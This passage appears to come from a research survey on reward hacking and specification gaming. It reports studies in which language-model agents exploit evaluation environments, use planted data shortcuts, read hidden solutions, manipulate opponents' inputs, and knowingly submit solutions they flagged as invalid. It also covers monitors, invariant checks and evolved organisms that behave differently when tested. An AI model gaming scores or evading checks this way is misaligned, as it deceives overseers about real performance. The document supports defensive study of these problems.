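- Hardened boundaries put the scoring program out of the agent's reach, protected the files that define the task, and rejected any output in the wrong format.
- Step verification checked intermediate results as well as the final one.
- Randomized outputs changed file names or inserted a random code that had to carry through all the steps, so an agent could not easily fake the results of a step it had skipped.

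| Environment | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| Original | 6.5% |
| Randomized outputs only | 5.2% |
| Step verification only | 4.4% |
| Reduced file access only | 4.1% |
| Hardened boundaries only | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

(The original rate of 6.5 percent is higher than the 4.6 percent that the 13 models averaged on standard tasks, presumably because it includes harder ones.)

No single change removed half of the exploits, but together they removed almost nine tenths. If their effects had been independent, about 1.3 percent of runs would still have contained an exploit. The actual figure was lower, perhaps because an agent often takes another shortcut when one is closed, which makes each change look less effective when tested alone.

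The stricter environment hardly changed the success rate, which went from 83.2 to 82.8 percent, a difference well within chance. But these figures include runs that reached the right answer through an exploit. The rate of correct results without an exploit was between 76.7 and 83.2 percent in the original environment and between 82.0 and 82.8 percent in the stricter one, so it fell by at most 1.2 percentage points and may have risen by as much as 6.1. A rise is plausible because o3 solved the log task without an exploit once the file with the stored codes was gone.

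The agents had the same three tools throughout, so the results are good evidence that changing the environment can prevent most exploits with little downside, at least for the kinds of exploit that Thaman's rules can detect. A subtler exploit might go undetected in both environments, and Thaman expects that designers will have to keep improving their defenses as models improve. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier.

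### Shortcuts in the data

An agent can also find a shortcut in the data it analyzes, without touching the verifier or any forbidden file. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) built three prediction tasks around planted shortcuts to measure how often agents would use them. Each task came with training data and a public test set on which the agent could score its predictions as often as it liked. The researchers also kept a hidden test set without the shortcut.

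In one task, each row of data belongs to an entity, such as a customer, and the number to predict is made up of three parts:

y = (a part that depends on the features) + (an offset for that entity) + noise.

The features account for 40 percent of the variation, a fixed offset for each entity accounts for another 40 percent, and noise accounts for the remaining 20 percent. A model that predicts from the features alone, as intended, has a typical error of at least 0.77 standard deviations. But every entity in the public test set also appears four times in the training data, so an agent can average those four values to capture the entity's offset and reduce the typical error to about 0.5. This doesn't work on the hidden test set, where the entities are new.

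In another task, every row in the public test set had near-copies in the training data with the same answer, and an agent that looked up the copies could reduce its public error to zero. In the remaining task, the answers were coin flips, so no legitimate method could score above 50 percent except by luck.

Seven agents made 180 runs each, in which they repeatedly changed their solution and checked its public score. Two language models judged whether each final solution was reward hacking, which means getting a high score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. They agreed on 93.6 percent of runs. On average, they judged 57.1 percent of runs to be reward hacking. The rate was 82.5 percent on the task with entities, 72.5 percent on the task with near-copies and 16.3 percent on the coin flips. Rates for individual agents ranged from 20.8 percent for Kimi K2.5, which recorded no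 experiments in more than half of its runs, to 76.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

The shortcut was available in every run, so differences between agents reflect whether they noticed it and were inclined to use it. Claude Opus 4.6 also solved tasks honestly more often than the other models when Bercovich and colleagues told it to cheat. This suggests that a model's tendency to cheat isn't fixed across different kinds of environments.

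The judges were told to also count solutions that ordinary optimization had produced, as long as they did well on the public data and badly on the hidden data, so the 57.1 percent is not a rate of deliberate cheating. Using a customer's past values to predict that customer's future ones is normal statistical practice, and the basic instructions told agents to get the lowest public error without mentioning new entities, so some agents may have just been following their instructions.

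In half of the runs, the instructions included a validity rule that removes most of this ambiguity. Under the rule, an improvement did not count if it seemed to depend on duplicated rows, overlapping entities or similar shortcuts. Agents were told not to keep such a solution and to report the problem. The rate of reward hacking fell from 60.2 percent without the rule to 54.0 percent with it. The 54.0 percent is stronger evidence of misbehavior than the overall average, because these agents had been told which shortcuts did not count.

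Most of the reduction came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24.4 points, from 62.2 to 37.8 percent. The other six agents' rates fell by an average of only 3.2 points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3 points, though this could be chance. Prasad and colleagues also asked agents to mark each experiment as valid, invalid or unsure, and to explain why. Among matched runs in which the agent recorded at least one experiment, the rate was 55.6 percent without this request and 56.3 percent with it.

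The rule left the score and the environment unchanged, so it was neither incentive distortion nor a restriction of the feasible set. Designers could not have used such a rule with most earlier agents, which could not follow instructions. An evolved circuit, for example, cannot be told to ignore a radio signal. GPT-5.4's response shows that an instruction can substantially change an agent's behavior. But the shortcut remained available and still improved the public score, so preventing its use depended on the agent following the rule.

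### Knowing that a route is invalid

The agents in physics simulators and games gave no sign of distinguishing an exploit from any other way to earn reward. The Q*bert agent's network, for example, turned screen images into joystick movements and could not represent what the game's makers had wanted. Language models can describe the designer's intention, and they sometimes use a shortcut even after writing that it violates that intention.

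To find out how common this is, Prasad and colleagues used another language model to classify what the agents wrote about their solutions in the 681 runs that both judges had labeled as reward hacking.

| What the agent wrote | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Identified the shortcut and presented it as a success | 42.7% |
| Questioned whether the method was valid | 16.6% |
| Mentioned only general concerns, such as overfitting | 33.0% |
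| Showed no awareness of a problem | 6.8% |

(The other 0.9 percent contained no usable text.) Prasad and colleagues conclude that agents frequently submitted exploits they recognized as invalid. The table shows this in about one run in six. In many more runs, the agent noticed the shortcut but treated it as a good method. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the method in 34.7 percent of its reward-hacking runs, compared with 1.1 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

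The validity rule affected what the agents wrote more clearly than what they submitted. Prasad and colleagues compared matched pairs of runs, one with the rule and one without, in which the agent used the shortcut both times. Agents questioned the method in 9.7 percent of these runs without the rule and in 26.5 percent with it. In that 26.5 percent, the agents had been told not to keep such a solution and wrote that it was questionable, but still submitted it.

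Thaman likewise found that, among models that reveal their reasoning, 72 percent of runs with an exploit contained an explicit reason for using it, usually efficiency. One model wrote that a folder probably contained precomputed results and that checking it would be faster than searching the logs. This shows that the model chose the shortcut knowingly, but not that it considered the shortcut forbidden. Written reasoning is also imperfect evidence of how a model reached its decision, because it can leave out factors that influenced the decision.

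The agent's reasoning is still useful for catching exploits. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how suspicious each trajectory looked, with a threshold that would wrongly flag 5 percent of honest ones. GPT-5.4 caught 82 percent of the exploits when it saw the agent's full reasoning, 62 percent when the researchers rewrote the reasoning to remove any explicit mention of cheating, and 44 percent when it saw only the agent's commands and the computer's output.

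## Finding and closing the gaps

Reading an agent's reasoning helps only if the agent writes it down. Evolved circuits, robots and game players don't, so a designer has to look at what the environment did. The designer can check its behavior against conditions that should always hold, or run a search and examine what it finds.

### Checking for things that cannot happen

An invariant is a condition that should hold at every step, whatever the agent does. A program can check invariants throughout training, and its author doesn't need to know which exploit to expect. In a physics engine, the most useful invariant concerns energy. A creature's motors can add only as much energy as the work they do, so at every step

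E′ − E ≤ h Σ τᵢωᵢ + tolerance,

where E and E′ are the total energy before and after the step, h is the step length, τᵢ is the torque of motor i, and ωᵢ is the speed at which its joint turns.

The tolerance is necessary because ordinary motion also produces small errors. With explicit Euler and steps of 0.01 seconds, the fast spring (w = 20) gained 4 percent of its energy at every step and the slow one (w = 2) only 0.04 percent. A tolerance of 1 percent per step would catch the fast spring but miss the slow one, whose gains still add up to 4 percent over one second, so it helps to check the total energy gain over a whole trial as well.

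Other physical checks are simpler. A speed limit catches a creature that a collision fault throws into the air. A limit on penetration depth, which the peg-insertion team measured, catches a limb driven deep into the ground. The program can catch a body that jumps through a wall between two steps by checking whether a line between the body's successive positions crosses the wall. In Feldt's aircraft simulation, comparing the aircraft's loss of momentum with the recorded force would probably have exposed the overflow, since an aircraft can't stop without a force.

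In a game, the invariants concern legal states. The program can check that the player is inside the map and that the number of keys held equals the number picked up minus the number used. The second check catches the free key from the canceled instruction, even if holding a key beside an open door is itself legal.

Somebody has to think of these conditions. *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (2022) lists five kinds of fault that automated game testers look for. Simple rules can find possible cases of crashes, getting stuck, and poor balance, but developers may have to define the other two, invalid states and glitches in graphics or sound, by hand.

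Invariants catch implementation errors much better than they catch features the designer overlooked, because many gaps break no invariant. The arm that forced its gripper open and the humanoid that slid on its hips both obeyed the laws of mechanics. The agents that copied finished code ran permitted commands on files they could read.

### Watching what the agent does

A sudden rise in the score is a good reason to watch the agent. Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump, and at first scored them by the highest point their center of gravity reached. Most stood about 15 centimeters tall and jumped about 7 centimeters, but some were tall towers that scored well without moving. He then scored the height of whichever block had started closest to the ground. According to Lehman and colleagues, some very tall creatures now scored almost ten times better. Watching them showed that each had a heavy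 "head" on a long pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which lifted the foot high without a jump.

The fault here was in the fitness function, and researchers could not have found it from the score alone. Watching the agent also takes little effort, since one recording may be enough. But researchers may need a warning sign to prompt them to watch, and some exploits give none. The StarCraft agents' rewards rose as the researchers had hoped, and the arm with the dead motor merely learned slowly. A sensible routine is to watch a random sample of trials as well as the best ones, from several training runs, because the bug in Q\*bert appeared in only one of three runs.

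### Making a suspicious result happen again

Once something looks wrong, the designer can run the same behavior in a second simulator. The cheapest version is the same engine with a shorter time step. If a creature swims ten times faster at h = 0.01 than at h = 0.001, the extra speed probably comes from integration errors. A different engine provides a stronger test, since it is less likely to contain the same collision bug. (It may still share a weakness, such as checking for contact only at the end of a step.)

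There are two ways to test a suspect policy in a second simulator, and each can mislead. Replaying the recorded commands often fails even when the behavior doesn't exploit a bug, because a tiny difference in one collision changes everything after it. Running the policy itself lets the agent react to such differences, but the policy can still fail just because it wasn't trained on the new dynamics. It therefore helps to run policies known not to exploit bugs as a comparison. If they lose a tenth of their reward in the second simulator and the suspect policy loses nearly all of its reward, there is good reason to think it exploits a bug in the first.

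A tester can isolate the cause of a strange event with a script that starts from a state saved just before the event, issues the same commands, and changes them one at a time to see which matter. Finding the commands that led to the event can be hard when only the final state is known. *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* describes an approach by Ahumada and Bergel that uses a genetic algorithm to reconstruct a sequence of actions leading to a given faulty state.

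The script also tests the repair, if the tester runs it enough times. When an exploit works in one attempt out of five, 14 failures in a row are enough to reject that success rate at the usual 5 percent level. But a partial repair might only have lowered the rate. In the maze, the leaking wall was still worth using at p = 0.06, and ruling out a rate that high takes 49 failures in a row.

### Agents that look for bugs

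An agent that exploits errors by accident can also be used to look for them. Game companies have a strong reason to use agents this way. Gillberg, Bergdahl and colleagues (2023), in *Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing in AAA Games*, report that the shooting game Battlefield V had 601 features that would take about half a million hours to test by hand, or 300 years of work. Studios already use scripted bots for much of this testing, but these bots follow the routes their programmers had in mind.

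Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021) at SEED, a research group at Electronic Arts (EA), compared a scripted bot with a learning agent in *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They built a small map in which one wall lacked a collision mesh, the invisible surface that makes an object solid. The scripted bot moved along a navigation mesh, a precomputed map of where characters are supposed to walk, and never tried the wall. The learning agent, which used ordinary game controls and earned reward for approaching its goals, soon walked through it. A navigation mesh is a version of P̂, the designer's picture of the environment, so a bot that follows it can't leave the intended feasible set by walking somewhere unexpected.

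That agent found the hole because the hole was a shortcut. To find faults that lead nowhere useful, Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, rewarded exploration itself. The program kept a list of visited points at least 5 meters apart, and an agent that reached a point earned

R = 0.5 · (1 − N/500),

where N is the number of visits to that point so far. Familiar places gradually became worthless, so the agents kept moving on. With 320 agents, it took about 24 hours to cover 90 percent of a map 500 meters square, full of jumps, climbable walls and elevators. An agent that moved at random reached only the easy parts.

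The designers marked the boundary of the legal area, and the program saved an agent's path only if it crossed that boundary at a new place. This method combines an invariant check with an active search. The saved paths revealed where the team had deliberately removed a collision box, as well as faults that nobody had planted. In one, agents got stuck between two objects until the physics engine threw them into the sky, so the team closed the gap. A map of the agents' routes also showed them climbing a sloping corner to a platform they were supposed to reach only by elevator.

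The search defined a state as a position, so nothing steered it toward unusual combinations of items or timing. *Wuji* (2019) covered more by rewarding progress as well as exploration, because an agent has to get through a game to reach the bugs that occur later. It found three previously unknown bugs in two commercial games, and the developers confirmed them.

How long it takes to test a game with learning agents depends heavily on how many agents can play at once. Bergdahl and colleagues needed between 50 million and a billion frames of play even for small maps. Gillberg and colleagues could run 250 agents at a time in Battlefield 2042, a multiplayer game that already supports many characters, but only 7 in Dead Space, a single-player game.

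### Language models and hockey players

Language models can begin testing a game without training on it. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes TITAN, a system that gives OpenAI's GPT-4o a summary of the game's state, a short list of recommended actions and a memory of what it has tried. TITAN detected 82 percent of the bugs that developers had already recorded in 20 tasks from two commercial online games. A version of *Wuji* with an hour per task detected about 45 percent, and professional testers who were new to the games detected about 18 percent.

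The percentages fit 9, 5 and 2 bugs out of 11, though the paper refers to nine bugs, so the sample was very small either way. TITAN also found four new bugs, and 30 percent of its alarms were false. It reports crashes, tasks on which it gets stuck, and actions that take much longer than usual. These faults stop a player, whereas an exploit typically lets the player finish too easily, which none of these checks is designed to detect. The list of sensible actions also steers the tester toward what experts expect a player to do. This helps it finish quests but may steer it away from the strange behavior through which earlier agents found gaps.

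Developers looking for exploits also face the problem that an ordinary learning agent keeps returning to the best one. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) studied this at EA in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, using a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. Human testers search the game's computer-controlled goalie for weaknesses that make scoring too easy. The researchers trained an agent against the goalie from scratch 20 times, and every run ended in one of two strategies, a snapshot from the left or a backhand from the right.

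RAID trains agents one after another and records each agent's average shot position and most common shot type. Later agents get no reward for a goal scored with the same type of shot from within 2 meters of that position, so they have to find another way to score. Training ten agents on a single computer took 14 hours, and training thirty took 48. In the first trial, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had found in sessions lasting hours.

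The researchers had restricted the agents' actions to what a person could do. An agent could act only once every five frames, and the program smoothed its stick movements. This was sensible because an exploit that no player can perform hardly matters to a game company, but many exploits were still possible.

The search itself had gaps. The program recorded a strategy only when an agent took a shot, so it missed agents that scored without shooting, which the researchers hadn't thought possible. Another agent shot from two places depending on where it started, so about a third of its shots fell outside the circle around their average position, and later agents could still earn reward for repeating those shots. By the end, most new agents failed to find any strategy that scored at least 10 percent of the time, which suggests that the search was running out of strategies it could find. But two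 searches with different random starts each found some that the other missed.

Fuchs and colleagues therefore warn against treating a second search that finds no exploits as proof of a repair. Developers can't rely on running the old agent against the new goalie either, because small changes in the goalie's behavior can make that agent fail even though the weakness remains. Human testers still have to imitate the old exploit themselves. They also have to decide which strategies count as exploits, since a good player is supposed to score often too.

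### Bugs planted on purpose

Nobody knows how many faults an environment contains, so the number found says little about the number missed. One way around this is to plant faults and count how often agents use them. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, did this with 21 text games for language models. They put each game inside a wrapper that gives the agent a small simulated file system. For every planted fault, the wrapper contains a function

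h(observation, action) = 1 if the action uses the fault, and 0 otherwise.

The designers know exactly where the fault is, so they don't need a human judge or a second language model to recognize its use. In some games, they hid a file with the solution, and reading it counts as a hack. In others, they changed the rules. Their version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, lets a player put a larger disk on a smaller one, and their Wordle accepts short guesses and fills in the missing letters correctly. In two-player games, the agent can find a file with its opponent's instructions, or another that lets it insert text into what the opponent reads.

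Twelve models played five series of three games in each environment. The rates below are the share of series in which a model used the fault at least once.

| Planted fault | Average rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden solution | 12.7% | 0–56.3% |
| Bug in the rules | 34.8% | 8–50% |
| Reading the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0–60% |
| Changing what the opponent reads | 3.8% | 0–31.4% |

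A model that doesn't exploit one fault may well exploit another. GPT-5.4 never read a hidden solution but used a bug in the rules in 28 percent of series. Gemini 3.1 Pro used a bug in only 8 percent but read its opponent's instructions in 34.3 percent. The samples are small. Each model played 25 series with a planted bug, five in each of five games, so 28 and 8 percent are seven series and two. Still, many of the differences are too large to be due to chance, and a designer who tested only for hidden files would have been misled about several models.

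In further tests with five models, harder puzzles generally led to more hacking. Explicitly forbidding hacking reduced it but did not eliminate it. In a series of ten Wordle games, a model that had read the solution once almost always did so again.

Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model may open a file out of curiosity or trigger a bug by mistake, and repeated use is only partial evidence of intent. The method also assumes that the original game has no bugs of its own. The function h detects only the bugs its designers planted, so an agent that found one already in the game would count as honest.

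Testers can also plant bugs to estimate how many a search misses. Suppose a tester plants ten bugs, and the search finds eight of them along with four that nobody planted. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the search catches about 80 percent of bugs, which suggests there are five real ones in total. But people can plant only the kinds of bugs they can imagine, and those are probably easier to find, so the estimate of real bugs is likely to be too low.

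### Removing the transition

The most direct way to close a gap is to change the transition function so that the unintended outcome is no longer possible. If the repair works, it holds for every policy and needs no further monitoring. Such repairs were enough to end the exploits in Sims's simulator and in NERO.

Punch's team was searching for a new low-energy carbon molecule similar to a buckyball, which is a hollow cage of carbon atoms. After the physicists ruled out placing every atom at the same point, the search found solutions that violated a different physical law.

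The patch excluded one kind of arrangement but left the energy model otherwise unchanged. A model of the forces between atoms is normally tested on arrangements that occur in nature or in a laboratory, so its errors on other arrangements go uncorrected, as do a learned simulator's errors in situations outside its recordings. Some of these errors give impossible arrangements excellent scores. When a patch excludes the best-scoring one, the optimizer moves to the next best. If a thousand kinds of impossible arrangement score better than every real molecule, the team has to make a thousand patches before it gets a valid result.

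The team could instead have allowed only arrangements close to those the model had been tested on. A single rule like this can exclude many errors at once, including unknown ones. But it would have severely limited this search, which was meant to find a structure nobody had seen before.

Sims needed to make few repairs, while Punch's team gave up after one, and nobody can tell beforehand whether a few repairs will be enough. The hide-and-seek team combined a change to the environment with a penalty, which is a reasonable precaution if agents might find a way around the change too.

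### Penalizing the exploit

A penalty leaves the transition in place and makes it less profitable. In the maze with the leaking wall at p = 0.2, the exploit policy makes 0.645 discounted crossings and is worth 0.582, against 0.358 for the honest route. If the agent loses an amount c each time it arrives on the far side, the honest route is better when

0.582 − 0.645c < 0.358,

which requires c to be more than about 0.35. If a detector sees only half of the crossings, c must be more than about 0.69, and if it sees a tenth of them, about 3.5.

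A larger penalty makes each false alarm more harmful. Suppose the detector catches half of the crossings and raises a false alarm at 1 percent of all other steps. The intended route is longer, so it triggers more false alarms than the exploit, and c must now be about 0.8. If false alarms occur at more than roughly 7 percent of these steps, no penalty is large enough, because raising it penalizes the intended route at least as much as the exploit.

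These figures hold only if the detector misses crossings at random, but an agent can learn which ones it misses. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms, small self-copying programs, from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested each mutant in a separate environment and eliminated it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then rose. The test environment always provided the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to recognize them and stop copying themselves during the test.

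Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the real one. This helped, but the organisms began to perform only some of the time the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performs them half of the time has a 50 percent chance of passing the test, and afterward it can still copy itself faster. A detector is harder to evade if it measures a behavior in the environment where that behavior is an advantage, and the repair that finally worked did this. Ofria tracked copying rates along each line of descent in the real environment and eliminated any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

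### Making exploits unreliable

Designers can also make the environment less predictable. In the 1990s, Nick Jakobi, who evolved robot controllers in simulation, proposed adding large random variation to the details of a simulator that don't match reality. A controller that relies on such a detail then succeeds in some trials and fails in others, so evolution favors controllers that rely on something else. Domain randomization extends the idea to modern simulators by randomly choosing new masses, friction and other settings for each trial.

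Suppose the leaking wall's fault appears only at certain step lengths, and the designer randomizes the step length so that the wall leaks in half of the trials. The agent can't tell which kind of trial it is in. Its best way to use the wall is to push up to nine times and then, if it is still on the near side, walk back and take the intended route. This is worth 0.351, just below the 0.358 for taking the intended route from the start. But if the wall leaks in 60 percent of trials, pushing up to eleven times before turning back is worth 0.393, and the exploit is again the best policy. Randomizing the floor's friction instead would have no effect if the collision code let the agent through at any friction.

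Sticky actions are a common form of randomness in Atari games. At each step, the environment ignores the agent's new command with probability 0.25 and repeats the previous one. An exploit that needs ten exact commands, each different from the one before, goes as planned only 5.6 percent of the time (0.75¹⁰). Ordinary play suffers less because an agent that sees it has moved too far can correct itself.

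Sticky actions barely affect an exploit that consists of one repeated command. If the honest route through the maze has eight turns and the exploit has two, and each unwanted repetition wastes one step, sticky actions lower the value of the honest route to 0.314 and that of the exploit only to 0.563. The table compares the repairs, all at p = 0.2.

| Repair | Honest route | Best policy that uses the wall |
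|---|---|---|
| None | 0.358 | 0.582 |
| Solid wall | 0.358 | 0 |
| Penalty of 0.4, all crossings seen | 0.358 | 0.324 |
| Penalty of 0.4, half of crossings seen | 0.358 | 0.453 |
| Wall leaks in half of trials | 0.358 | 0.351 |
| Sticky actions | 0.314 | 0.563 |

In one experiment on learning, simulated agents had to find out which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers always alternated the two, so the best agents ignored the objects and did the opposite of whatever had last been right. According to Lehman and colleagues, presenting the objects in random order easily solved the problem, and it presumably didn't hinder agents that learned to tell food from poison.

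Randomness helped less in other cases. In the learned version of Doom, it helped only up to a point. The Q\*bert exploit dominated the average score despite random delays at the start, and randomizing outputs was the least effective of Thaman's four changes.

Randomness seems to work best when the designer knows which regularity the agent depends on and can vary exactly that. An exploit that has become unreliable still exists, and it may return if the agent is later deployed in a version without the noise or if a stronger agent learns to react to the noise.

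### What a proof can cover

None of these methods shows that no gap remains. When a search finds nothing, a different search method, a different reward or more computing might still reveal a gap. Even thousands of clean trials only put an upper bound on how often the tested policies are likely to use an exploit, and an untested policy might use it every time.

For a small environment, a designer can do better by checking every state. A maze of 30 by 30 squares, in which the agent faces one of four directions and may or may not hold a key, has 7,200 states. With six actions, there are 43,200 combinations of state and action. A computer can check them all in moments, even though there are far too many possible action sequences to try. The program tries every action from the initial state, adds each new state it reaches to a list, and repeats this from each state on the list until no new ones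 appear. If no state on the list has the agent on the far side of the wall, no policy can get it there.

This also lists rare faults, such as a leak that occurs once in a million pushes, provided that the program follows every outcome with a nonzero probability. If the program runs the environment's actual code, the result doesn't depend on a hand-written model, whereas a shield's guarantee does.

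Such a check can also show that a suspicious result is correct. Babak Hodjat's team evolved rules for a standard problem in which a circuit has to pass on one of several input signals. One solution seemed to have too few rules to be correct, so the team ran it on every possible case, expecting to find a bug in the scoring, but it passed them all. The rules relied on the order in which the system evaluated them, and that order supplied part of the logic.

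The method quickly becomes impractical for larger environments. Two coordinates stored as 64-bit numbers allow about 10³⁸ combinations, so checking a continuous simulator requires a simplified model of it, and a proof about that model applies to the simulator only where the two match. The check must also include everything that affects the outcome, such as the wrapper and the verifier. It covers only the properties the designer chose to check, so a proof that the agent stays inside the maze doesn't rule out unintended behavior within it.

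### The case for leaving gaps open

Lehman and colleagues call these exploits efficient debugging, because they reveal hidden faults that might spoil a later experiment. Past cases support this view. An evolutionary algorithm found a bug in Q\*bert that decades of human play had apparently missed, and Feldt's braking controllers helped to start search-based software engineering. Electronic Arts now trains agents to find bugs. The argument is strongest for simulators, where an exploit wastes little more than computing time. It is much weaker for agents that act on real systems, because an agent may cause damage the first time it exploits a fault.

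Tightening an environment can also exclude good solutions. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved the connections between light sensors and wheels in small robots that had to drive toward a lamp. They wondered whether evolution would find the textbook solution, in which each sensor drives the opposite wheel and the robot steers toward the light in small corrections. Many robots instead approached the lamp in spinning loops. Spinning looked inefficient, but it kept working at high motor speeds, where the textbook robot couldn't turn fast enough. It also coped better with differences between individual robots and was less likely to get them stuck in corners. A designer who had prohibited spinning to keep the robots on course would have excluded the better solution without knowing it.

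Other restrictions exclude almost no useful solutions. Christian Gagné and colleagues used evolution to design a system of lenses that was twice as good as the best designs from an earlier study. It met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 meters thick. A limit on thickness would have excluded that design, presumably without excluding any that could be built.
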